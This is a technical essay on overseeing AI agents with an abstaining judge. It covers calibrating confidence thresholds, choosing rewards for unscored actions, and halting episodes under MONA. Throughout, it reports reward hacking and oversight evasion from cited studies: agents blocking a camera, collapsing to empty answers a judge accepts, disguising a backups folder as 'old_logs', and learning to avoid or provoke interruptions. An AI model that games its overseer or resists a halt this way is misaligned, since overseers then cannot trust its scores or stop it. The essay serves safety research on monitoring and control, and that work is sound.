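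The total cost is lowest at 2,000 abstentions. Chow's rule also gives 2,000, because the group with a 15% error rate is above the 10% threshold and the group with a 4% error rate is below it. The company's overseer abstains on only 800 actions, but these already fill its engineers' day. Of the options in the table, 800 abstentions has the lowest total cost if each one costs between 1.5 and 4.5. An abstention may well cost that much when the engineers are fully booked, so the threshold may need to change with the length of the queue.

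Chow's 10% applies to each action, whereas selective risk is an average over all the actions the overseer scores. If the company only required a selective risk below 10%, the overseer could score every action, including the 400 on which it is wrong three times out of four. In this example, applying Chow's rule at 10% gives a selective risk of 1.75%. A company that wants to limit the average should first work out which average its costs imply.

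### Choosing the threshold from reviewed cases

Jung and colleagues give a procedure for finding a confidence threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit α. The procedure can fail if the reviewed cases happen to be unusually easy, so the user also chooses how high a probability of failure, δ, to accept.

1. Collect a calibration set of cases with trusted human verdicts. Have the overseer judge them all, and record its verdict and confidence for each.
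2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as a confidence of 0.999. Count the cases that reach it, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate R at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases is still at least δ. One finds it by solving Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ for R, with i running from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n.
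4. If the bound is at or below α, the threshold passes. Lower it a little and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Because the thresholds are tested in order, one that is too loose can be chosen only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most δ. The tests therefore don't need to be stricter when more thresholds are added. If one instead tried a hundred thresholds and picked the loosest that passed, a threshold that is too loose could easily pass by luck.

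Suppose the company calibrates a separate threshold for deletions, which its overseer judges less reliably than routine work. The company has 500 past deletions that engineers have checked, and sets both α and δ to 10%. All the stricter thresholds have passed.

- At a confidence of 0.95, the overseer scores 200 deletions and gets 12 wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. The upper bound is 8.8%, because at that true rate only one set of 200 in ten would contain 12 errors or fewer. The threshold passes.
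- At 0.90, it scores 300 and gets 26 wrong. The observed rate of 8.7% is below the limit, but the upper bound is 11.1%. The threshold fails, and testing stops. With 22 errors it would have passed.

The company keeps the threshold at 0.95, which gives 40% coverage. Someone who looked only at the observed rates would have chosen 0.90, which gives 60% coverage.

Lower limits require more scored cases. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 22 cases to pass at α = 10%, 114 at 2% and 230 at 1%. The sequence also has to start at a threshold that enough cases reach, or it will fail immediately. The most dangerous actions need the lowest limits, but a company will often have few reviewed examples of them.

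Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with human judges, 500 calibration cases and δ = 10%. They used three models, GPT-4-turbo and two weaker ones, and passed a case to the next model when one was unsure. Each model had its own threshold, calibrated with a third of δ on the cases the earlier models had left unjudged. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the models together judged 55.7% of the cases on average and met the target in 90.8% of the runs. GPT-4-turbo alone, with an uncalibrated threshold of 90% on its own confidence, judged 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42.0% of the runs.

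Calibration without the upper bound did little better. When Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold so that the observed error rate was just below 10%, coverage was 57.7% and 47.5% of the runs met the target. This is expected, since a threshold set right at the limit will exceed it about half the time. These runs used a single model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the safety margin reduces coverage only slightly.

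Some of the cases that remain unscored may be impossible to settle. In a separate test on chat answers, an average of 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the models left unscored, compared with 90.2% on the others.

### When training changes the agent

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. At every target level, they still met the target in more than 90% of the runs. Coverage fell somewhat, for instance from 63.2% to 55.4% at a target of 85%. This is encouraging for an overseer that meets a new but similar agent, though the test did not include chatbots trained on the judges' scores.

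An agent's behavior changes during training in response to the overseer's scores. Suppose that 4 of the 200 scored deletions were of folders that were named like old logs but held the only copy of something, and that the overseer overrated all four, which accounts for 4 of its 12 errors. If training raises the share of such deletions from 2% to 20% and the error rate on the rest stays the same, the selective risk rises from 6% to about 23%, with no change in the overseer's confidence.

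This can happen quickly. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted answers that were close to the correct one. By about the 50th training step, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics with an AI judge, five of which collapsed. In most of those five, the model converged on empty answers, which the judge accepted, within about 170 steps.

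An agent can also become too capable for its overseer to judge reliably, even without exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, presumably because strong models make more plausible mistakes. That comparison was between different models, and they note that nobody has yet directly measured how much such fixed tests understate the exploitable errors that appear during training.

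MONA reduces this problem but does not remove it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the current action look good to the overseer.

The company therefore has to recalibrate, which requires fresh cases from the current agent. Reviewers have already judged the escalated cases, but those all fall below the threshold and can't be used to measure errors above it. Engineers must also check a random sample of the deletions that the overseer scored above the threshold. Checking 200 of them at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, more than a full day's work for all five engineers, and costs $4,000.

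Repeated recalibration also weakens the guarantee. If each threshold has a 10% chance of being too loose, about two out of twenty could be. To be 90% sure that all twenty hold, the company would have to set δ at 0.5% each time. At that level, 12 errors in 200 give an upper bound of 11.7%, so the threshold that passed before now fails. The company would have to use larger samples or accept lower coverage.

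Neither Jung and colleagues nor Egashira and colleagues suggest how often to recalibrate. It would be sensible to recalibrate after a fixed amount of training, and earlier if the mix of actions or the coverage changes suddenly. Coverage is easy to monitor because measuring it requires no human verdicts. If it rises when the overseer hasn't changed, the agent may have improved, or it may have found actions that make the overseer overconfident. Engineers should pause training on deletions until they know which.

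Egashira and colleagues ran the closest experiment to regular correction, replacing a faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals during training. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough when the faulty checker alone had only stalled progress. When the faulty checker alone had caused a collapse, correcting one step in ten slowed the decline, and correcting one in two prevented it. In most cases the model kept the behavior that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers. Occasional good scores may therefore protect performance without making the overseer's other scores more reliable.

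### The objection from noisy foresight

One might object that an overseer could simply guess instead of abstaining, because MONA worked in a gridworld even when the overseer's forecasts were poor. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the true value of each state for an agent that does the task as intended, then added random noise with an average of zero and used the result as the foresight reward. More noise made the fully myopic agent less consistent, but even with a lot of noise, they could find a longer optimization horizon at which the agent did well without hacking.

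However, the longer horizon that compensates for noise also makes multi-step hacking more likely, which MONA is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues could pick a safe horizon because they could see when the agent hacked in a gridworld. A result in their appendix favors abstaining, since the agent avoided hacking better with no foresight reward than with a very noisy one. Without that reward, though, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

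The noise was also fairly harmless, because it was no more likely to overrate blocking the camera than to underrate it. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given whether the answer is right, it is unrelated to the task and the answer, so the agent cannot learn to cause it. They call an error systematic if it depends on a feature of the task or the answer, such as a keyword, which the agent may be able to learn to produce. An overseer that guesses from a command's wording makes systematic errors.

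Some systematic errors are more harmful than others. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already showed the wrongly rewarded behavior and on how good the answers showing it were compared with the model's other answers. Common behavior led to collapse when it went with worse answers and usually made progress stall when it went with better ones. Rare behavior that went with worse answers tended to die out.

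Farquhar and colleagues also had success with an overseer that had a systematic blind spot. In their programming experiment, the overseer rewarded tests for being correct and ignored whether they covered the problem. The myopic agent didn't exploit this, because easy tests earned it nothing extra at that step. Ignoring a flaw is therefore less dangerous under MONA than rewarding it, as the overseer that gives 0.9 to the deletion of the only backups does.

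The noisy-foresight result is best understood as evidence about L, the loss from a wrong score. If errors are random and mostly average out, L may be 2 instead of 10, and with c = 1 the overseer should abstain only when the chance of error is above 50%. L is not zero even for random errors, since in one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards of a random 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. L should be much higher where an agent could learn to trigger the error.

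The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but training with it ended with a worse result. Similarly, a stricter threshold could lower an overseer's selective risk but leave errors that are mostly overratings. The company should therefore count overrated and underrated deletions separately in its calibration set and set a separate limit for overratings.

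## What reward the agent gets when the score is withheld

When the overseer abstains, the developer has to choose how training treats the unscored action. The developer can leave the action out, or assign it zero, a fixed penalty, the average of the other scores, or a cautiously low estimate of the missing score. The choice also affects the actions that the overseer did score, because the training algorithm learns from each action's advantage over a shared baseline, usually the average reward of the actions the agent might have taken.

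Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maintenance agent has three ways to deal with a slow storage server. It restarts one service (A) with probability 0.5, reboots the whole server during working hours (B) with probability 0.3, and runs a repair command the overseer has never seen (C) with probability 0.2. The overseer scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and abstains on C. If the developer records a zero for C, the baseline is

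0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.46.

The table shows the advantages under each choice. The lower estimate of 0.1 is the 10% quantile from the earlier example of an unfamiliar repair command, whose score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Treatment of C | Baseline | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.46 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Penalty of −1 | 0.26 | +0.54 | −0.06 | −1.26 |
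| Left out | 0.575 | +0.225 | −0.375 | none |
| Average of the scored actions (0.575) | 0.575 | +0.225 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Lower estimate (0.1) | 0.48 | +0.32 | −0.28 | −0.38 |

If C deserves 0.1, the last row is exactly right. If C deserves 0.9, its advantage should be +0.26, but none of the five choices reinforces it.

### A zero or a fixed penalty

The effect of recording a zero for a missing score depends on the scale. If the overseer's scores ran from −1 to 0, it would give A −0.2 and B −0.8, which mean the same as their earlier scores, but a zero for C would be the best possible score. The baseline would be −0.34 and the advantages +0.14 for A, −0.46 for B and +0.34 for C, so training would reinforce the unjudged command more than the good one. Adding the same constant to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, but the zero for a missing score stays fixed when the real scores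 shift. Many reward models have no fixed zero point, as Xu and colleagues explain, so a developer who records a zero may not know whether it rewards or punishes the action.

Under MONA, the overseer abstains only on the foresight reward, so a developer who drops that reward and keeps the immediate one can effectively score the foresight part as zero without noticing. For example, deleting a folder frees space at once, so a deletion the overseer couldn't judge would get full credit for the space and no deduction for the risk. The developer should therefore withhold both rewards.

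A large enough penalty makes the unjudged action look bad on any scale, but it also distorts the comparison between the other actions. With a penalty of −1 for C, B's advantage is only −0.06, so training hardly discourages rebooting the server during working hours. With a penalty of −2, B's advantage would be +0.14, and training would reinforce the reboot. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, does not help, because the penalty inflates the standard deviation too. The gap between A and B shrinks from 2.07 standard deviations with C left out to 0.88 with the penalty of −1.

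In some groups, this division also makes the size of the penalty irrelevant. If fifteen proposals all score 0.5 and the overseer abstains on the sixteenth, any reward below 0.5 gives that proposal an advantage of −√15, or about −3.87, whether the developer records 0.4 or −10. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which one correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 when half of the answers are correct.

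Yue and Vance had the same problem when they used the credit for "I don't know" to control how often a model says it. Dividing by the standard deviation canceled the size of the credit within a group, so they stopped doing that and set the credit to 0.85. Even then, their two models said "I don't know" to only 17% and 5% of the questions, compared with 63% and 61% when the same judge used a strict threshold. With the lenient threshold, the judge still rewarded wrong answers, and a higher credit for "I don't know" could not make up for that. An overseer that scores too readily probably has the same weakness, because changing the reward for unscored actions does not stop it from scoring bad actions highly.

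### Leaving the action out

Leaving C out comes closest to giving no signal, but C's probability still changes. Many agents use a softmax policy, which assigns each action a number (a logit) and makes its probability proportional to e^logit. When the advantages average out to zero, as they do here, a training step changes each logit on average by

step size × probability × advantage.

With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.1125, B's falls by 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.1125, and C's stays the same. But the probabilities must add up to 1, and A gains more weight than B loses, so C's probability falls from 20% to 19.5%. If the agent had started with A at 20% and B at 60%, C's probability would have risen at first, to at most 22.4%, and then fallen. In both cases, C's probability gradually falls toward zero as A's approaches 1, even if C is the best of the three.

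A real agent's neural network has no separate logit for every command, so reinforcing A may also make C more or less likely, depending on how similarly the network represents them.

Leaving an action out can be even less neutral if the developer skips the update for C but mistakenly keeps a placeholder zero for it in the baseline. A's advantage is then +0.34 and B's is −0.26. These average to more than zero, so training raises the combined probability of the scored actions and lowers C's. In the example, C's probability falls twice as fast as when the developer also removes C from the baseline.

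The developer may also overlook the KL term that GRPO usually includes, which pulls the agent back towards the model it started from. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this term still acts when the advantage is zero. That may be welcome for an unjudged action, since it limits how far training on other actions can move the agent from its original behavior, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

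### Filling in an average or a lower estimate

Filling in the average of the scored actions for C gives the same advantages as leaving C out, unless the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In the example, the extra value at the average makes the standard deviation smaller, so A's and B's advantages end up about 12% larger.

The developer's choice of average matters. Suppose three proposals for a difficult task score 0.1 each and the overseer abstains on the fourth. If the developer fills in the group's average of 0.1, training neither reinforces nor discourages the fourth proposal. If the developer instead fills in the overseer's long-run average of 0.5, the fourth becomes the only proposal that training reinforces, with an advantage of +1.73 after division by the standard deviation. On an easy task, where the other proposals score 0.9, filling in 0.5 would strongly discourage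 the unscored proposal.

A lower estimate can reflect how much the overseer knows. An unfamiliar command that should score between 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.5, while one that could score between 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.1. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. The estimate also shifts with the scale. If scores ran from −1 to 0, the estimate of 0.1 would become −0.9, and all the advantages in the table would stay the same.

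Using the lower estimate as the reward creates a consistent bias against anything unfamiliar, including Move 37 and the right repair command for a rare fault. The estimate is also cautious only if the range it comes from reflects how uncertain the overseer should be. An overseer that is overconfident about a deletion may put its lower estimate at 0.85.

### When the overseer can judge none of the proposals

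If the agent works on a storage system that the overseer doesn't know, the overseer may abstain on every proposal in a group. Whether the withheld score is replaced with a zero, a penalty or an average, all the proposals then get the same reward and their advantages are zero. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes the general case in GRPO, where the update contrasts the samples within a group and so has nothing to contrast when their rewards are identical. Many large training systems discard these groups and draw new ones, which is called dynamic sampling.

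Lower estimates are rarely identical. Suppose the four proposals get 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. After division by the standard deviation, the highest has an advantage of +1.34, the same as if the overseer had scored the group 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Differences that may be only noise in the estimates then count as much as real judgments.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) found in a related experiment that such small differences can ruin a model. Yu trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a penalty of up to 0.3 for length. When every answer to a problem was wrong, the rewards differed only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation turned those differences into full-sized advantages for giving up quickly. The model started at about 71.5% accuracy, and the table shows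 its accuracy after 40 steps.

| Which groups the training ignored | Final accuracy (average of four runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Groups with identical total rewards | 4.0% |
| Groups in which all answers were right or all were wrong | 75.4% |

The filter on total rewards failed because the length penalty made rewards vary within nearly every group. When Yu stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the model stayed between 71.8% and 74.7% in those two unsafe set-ups, though each had only one run. Neither a penalty that favored long answers nor one for a missing answer format caused a collapse, so the outcome depends heavily on which behavior the small differences in reward favor. Noise in an overseer's estimates may be harmless, but estimates that are higher for shorter explanations, for example, may do harm.

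The developer can avoid the problem by filtering on whether the overseer gave a score rather than on the filled-in number. However, discarded groups may have to be replaced. With the safe filter, 29 of Yu's 40 training steps on DAPO, a system that uses dynamic sampling, needed a second batch of problems. If the maintenance company redraws every group that its overseer cannot judge, training shifts towards tasks the overseer knows. Coverage in the training batches will rise even though the overseer has not improved, and the agent will get no practice on the unfamiliar storage system.

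### Treating a hidden reward as unknown

Researchers at the University of Alberta have worked out a formal account of missing rewards. The standard description of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which specifies states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action. A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. If the true reward is r, the agent receives

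- r, when the monitor reveals it;
- ⊥, when the monitor hides it.

The symbol ⊥ means "unobserved" and is not a number. The agent's goal is still to maximize the true rewards, seen and unseen, minus any penalty for monitoring. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The task has not changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. Deleting the only backups is just as harmful when the overseer abstains as when it gives a score.

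Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested what happens when an agent ignores this distinction. Their simulated robot gets 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At any step it can choose to see its reward, which subtracts 0.2. The reward for the action itself is the same whether or not the robot sees it. An agent that treated a hidden reward (⊥) as zero kept choosing to see its reward at every step. An agent that skipped the hidden rewards learned to choose this whenever it watered a plant. Only an agent that used the observed rewards to predict the hidden ones learned to water the plants without monitoring, and it came close to the best possible result.

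That solution requires the agent to see each kind of reward at some point. Kazemipour and colleagues address rewards that it may never see. An optimistic agent, which assumes that untried actions are good until it observes otherwise, fails here. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin far away, and a button that reveals the coins' values but reduces the agent's reward. The optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button. Because it never sees what the coin was worth, it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the small coin. An overseer that assumes unfamiliar actions are good could keep approving a bad repair command for the same reason.

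Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm instead assumes the worst. If the agent has never observed the reward for an action, the algorithm gives that action the lowest reward possible in the environment. This leads to the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with what the agent can observe (a minimax-optimal policy). Pessimism alone would also stop the agent from trying actions whose rewards it could have seen with a little effort. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for seeking out unseen rewards. In those episodes, an action that the agent has tried n times without seeing its reward earns a bonus of

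1 − e^(−β/n),

which is an upper limit on the chance that another try will reveal the reward. With β = 3, for instance, the bonus is 0.95 after one try, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent looks hard at first and gradually gives up.

In a test grid, some cells had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. The new, pessimistic algorithm learned to avoid them and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. Parisi and colleagues' earlier algorithm kept walking through those cells because its random initial guesses about them were never corrected. The pessimistic algorithm did better in 43 of 48 test environments and about equally well in the other five. The grid favored pessimism, though, since the hidden rewards really were the worst possible. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would also avoid a treasure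 whose reward was hidden.

Assuming the worst case would give a company a very low estimate of the reward, because almost any unfamiliar command could conceivably destroy data. A less extreme method is to predict the missing reward and allow for error. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the robot saw its rewards in only one half of a room, and its predictions carried over almost perfectly to plants in the other half. But when the unmonitored half also held cacti, which the robot had never seen and should not water, it watered them about as often as the plants.

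To make the robot cautious, they trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. At each step, the algorithm drew ten predictors and improved the policy using either the average of the five most pessimistic or the single most pessimistic one. With one predictor, the robot had watered a certain type of unknown plant about four times per episode, though this figure varied widely between runs. Both cautious versions cut that by about 80%. This caution did not extend to the familiar plants in the unmonitored half, which both versions watered 16% to 17% more often than before.

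Disagreement among these predictors is meaningful because, unlike reward models trained only on comparisons, they all learn from rewards on a fixed scale.

These results all come from small simulated worlds, and they assume that the monitor either reveals the true reward or hides it. An overseer will sometimes break this assumption by confidently giving a wrong score, such as 0.9 for deleting the backups. The agents in these experiments also plan ahead, so they can take extra steps to have an action observed. An agent trained with MONA gains nothing from doing that, which leaves the developer to decide which unjudged actions to send to a reviewer.

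### What each choice encourages

Let w be the reward that an action gets when the overseer abstains. An action that would have scored below w gets more reward if the overseer cannot judge it, while one that would have scored above w gets more if it looks familiar enough to be scored. The agent doesn't have to plan this, since training reinforces whichever version of an action gets more reward. Leaving an action out has much the same effect as setting w to the average score of the scored actions, which is 0.575 in the example.

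When w equals the average, the agent can avoid the penalty for a bad action by making the action hard to judge. If it buries the reboot in a long, unusual script and the overseer abstains, the advantage rises from −0.375 to 0, so training neither reinforces the script nor discourages the reboot. If w is above the average, training reinforces actions that the overseer cannot judge. In the extreme case, w is 0 on a scale from −1 to 0, and no judged action can score higher.

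Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how strongly a fixed reward for something uncheckable attracts language models. In one of their tasks, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. The answer "buggy" came with an input on which the function should fail, and earned r if a test confirmed the failure. The answer "correct" always earned b, because a test can reveal a bug but cannot prove that there is none. If a share p of the model's bug reports pass the test, reporting a bug earns p × r on average. On a buggy program, training should therefore favor the honest answer if

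p × r > b.

They tested this rule on code, on logic puzzles, and on school mathematics where the model could say "I don't know" for a fixed reward. No run that started with p × r above b ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest kind of answer in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Some runs that started slightly below the threshold recovered because the model got better at finding bugs before it stopped trying. When the reward for reporting a bug was random, with the same average at the start, getting better at finding bugs did not raise the reward, and every run below the threshold collapsed.

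Suppose the maintenance agent earns 0.8 for a sound routine repair, 0 for an unsound one, and a fixed 0.5 for an action that the overseer doesn't judge. If 60% of its repairs are sound, they earn 0.48 on average, and the agent drifts towards actions that the overseer cannot judge. At 70%, repairs earn 0.56, and the agent drifts back towards them. The danger is therefore greatest early in training, when the agent is least skilled. Bottman and Oblomkov found that it helps to start with a generous reward for checkable work and cut it once the model has improved. On their harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the cut, while models trained at the reduced reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. A developer could similarly start with a low w and raise it later.

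Setting w too low also causes problems. When Bottman and Oblomkov made the reward for reporting bugs very generous (p × r at three times b), two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. Training on the buggy programs had also affected how the models judged the correct ones. A heavy penalty for repair commands the overseer can't judge could likewise teach the agent to avoid unfamiliar commands in general, including those that are the only way to fix a fault.

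A low w also gives the agent more reason to make an unusual action look ordinary. Suppose the overseer would abstain on deleting the only backups if it knew what they were, but scores the deletion 0.9 when the agent calls the folder "old_logs". The misleading name then raises the reward by 0.325 if w is the average, by 0.8 if it is the lower estimate, by 0.9 if it is zero, and by 1.9 if it is a penalty of −1. Of these four options, the penalty, which is meant to prevent dangerous deletions, creates the strongest incentive to disguise one, and a successful disguise turns an abstention into a confident error.

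MONA limits these incentives to a single step. The agent therefore gets no credit for switching off a log now to keep the overseer from judging its later actions. This holds unless halting the episode affects the rewards of earlier actions.

No value of w removes both incentives, so it makes sense to choose a separate value for each type of action. For restarts and other steps that are easy to undo, the company can leave unjudged actions out. Some bad actions will not be discouraged, but they do little damage, and the agent has less reason to disguise anything or avoid new commands. For deletions, a lower estimate is safer, provided the overseer reads the folder's contents itself rather than relying on the agent's description. A developer can also add a reward later, once a reviewer has settled the case. If coverage falls during training while the tasks stay the same, w is probably too high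 for some type of action, and the agent is learning to do things the overseer cannot judge.

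## When to halt the episode

If the overseer only withholds an action's score, the agent may still carry out the action. To prevent that, the overseer can refuse the action and let the agent try something else, pause the agent until a reviewer has decided, or halt the episode. In ordinary reinforcement learning, halting also changes what the agent learns, because it cuts off later rewards the agent expected.

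### Refusing, pausing and halting

Refusing is enough when the rest of the task doesn't depend on the action. If the maintenance agent proposes to delete a folder and the overseer can't judge the consequences, the agent can leave the folder alone as long as there are other ways to free the space. A refusal can also lead the agent to supply the information the overseer was missing. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a second model, the classifier, that checks risky commands before they run. The classifier blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value it can't see. Once the agent writes out the full path, that block no longer applies, and the classifier can apply its other rules on deletions.

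Pausing makes sense when later steps depend on the reviewer's answer and the system can safely wait for it. For example, an old database with unknown users can keep running while an engineer calls the department that may need it. But if the agent has taken a service offline for an upgrade and then proposes a repair command the overseer doesn't know, customers have no service until a reviewer answers. Before the upgrade begins, the overseer should look for steps where a pause would keep the service offline. Alternatively, it can have the agent restore the old version before waiting.

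Halting the episode makes sense when the overseer could not judge the next steps any better than the current one and no reviewer will be free soon. It also makes sense when the overseer doubts the agent rather than one action, for instance because the agent keeps trying to get around a refusal. Like pausing, halting requires a safe state to stop in, since an upgrade abandoned halfway may do more damage than a finished one.

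None of the three undoes an action that has already run. The overseer can let a restart go ahead and decide afterwards, but it has to decide on a deletion before the deletion runs. It can intervene only between steps, so if a script of forty commands counts as one step, it gets one chance to stop the script. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable damage, and note that this may severely constrain very capable agents.

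### What a halt is worth to the agent

Suppose an action earns r and leads to a state s′, from which an ordinary agent expects further rewards worth v(s′). The action is worth r + γ·v(s′) if the episode continues, where γ is the discount factor, and r if the overseer halts it. If γ = 1, an agent that expects another +5 loses 5 from a halt, while an agent that faces 200 more steps at −0.01 each gains 2. Training teaches the first agent to avoid states where the overseer halts, and the second to seek them. The same agent can learn to do both, keeping its actions familiar to avoid a halt when a job is going well and proposing something bizarre to cause one when it is stuck.

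*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, makes the same point in general: an agent is indifferent to a shutdown that gives no reward only when its expected future reward is exactly zero. In one of the environments, a reward-maximizing agent takes a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption. Similarly, the camera in Camera Dropbox ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera increases the total reward if blocking it and pushing in the second box together take fewer than 100 extra steps.

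An agent that can predict the end of an episode may also behave differently just before it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but every step in the trap subtracts 1. An agent that knows how many steps remain learns to jump at the last moment, because the episode ends before any penalty applies. In a simulated hopping task, agents that knew the remaining time threw themselves forward at the end to gain distance and fell.

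An overseer that always halts after an unfamiliar command could create the same incentive, because the episode would end before any missing files reduced the agent's reward. Withholding the immediate reward along with the foresight reward prevents this.

### Termination and truncation

The last-minute jump pays because training treats the end of the episode as the end of all rewards. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending. Termination results from the state the agent has reached, such as a completed task, and leaves no further rewards to earn. Truncation is an arbitrary cutoff, usually a time limit, after which the agent could have kept earning. Pardo and colleagues give the two endings different learning targets:

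- termination: r
- truncation: r + γ·v̂(s′)

Here v̂(s′) is an estimate of the rewards the agent would still have earned. Pardo and colleagues use the second target for any ending that the environment itself didn't cause, which would include a halt by the overseer. The target then includes the +5 that one agent expected and the −2 that the other would have received over its 200 penalized steps, so neither gains or loses from the halt. The trap also stops being attractive, because with γ = 0.9 a penalty of 1 per step forever is worth −10, which makes the last-minute jump worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.

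Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, and cut episodes off after three steps. An agent that treated the cutoff as a termination always headed for the closest goal, even when it could not get there in time, while an agent that treated it as a truncation headed for the more valuable goal. When cutoffs were treated as truncations, a simulated hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction in other movement tasks, especially those where agents often reach the time limit.

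Those cutoffs came at arbitrary points, but an overseer halts in unfamiliar states, where v̂ is probably least accurate. If the agent would have earned 5 by continuing but v̂ is 7, it gains 2 from the halt. Training may never correct this error, because the agent never continues from that state. GRPO has no v̂, so a developer using it would have to train a separate estimator.

Truncation has a further drawback when the agent is planning to hack its reward. If the agent expects a reward of 5 because it is about to block a camera, the estimate credits it with that reward even though it never carried out the hack. The agent becomes indifferent to the halt, but training still reinforces the steps it took toward the hack.

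### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to build agents that learn neither to prevent nor to seek interruptions. In the paper, an interruption temporarily overrides the agent's choices without ending the episode. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

They prove that Q-learning, a classic algorithm, already meets this standard, though only if it explores enough. Its target for an action is

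r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state. The target uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next, so an operator who forces a different action doesn't change it. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the agent really takes. Interruptions therefore affect what it learns, but a simple modification fixes this.

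Q-learning's protection depends on how the developer records the interruption. One of the Q-learning agents in Pardo and colleagues' grid learned distorted values because it treated each cutoff as a termination, which reduces the learning target to the immediate reward r. The proof also doesn't cover most agents built on language models, because developers usually train these with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification.

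Some proposed corrections resemble truncation. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky summarizes Orseau and Armstrong's approach as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers giving the agent extra reward to offset its loss, and also proposes moving it into a simulation in which it seems to keep earning rewards. The extra reward has to match the loss, because an agent that receives 6 for a halt that loses it 5 will learn to provoke halts.

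### Halting under MONA

MONA avoids the problem by leaving later rewards out of the objective. Farquhar and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that, when choosing action aᵢ, a MONA agent has a control incentive on the state sᵢ that the action affects and on that step's two rewards, rᴵ and rᴬ. It has none on the later states sᵢ₊₁ to s_T or on the later rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all those later states and rewards.

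An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive on X exists only if a path of arrows runs from the action through X to a reward that counts in the objective. Under MONA, an action still influences later states and rewards, but those rewards don't count towards the action's score, so no path through those states or rewards reaches anything the agent is trying to maximize.

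A halt after step i removes only later steps, so under MONA it doesn't hurt the agent that expected +5 or help the agent with 200 penalized steps ahead. The developer doesn't need v̂ and can ignore the difference between termination and truncation. The overseer can halt as often as it needs to without teaching the agent to avoid or provoke halts because of their effect on later rewards.

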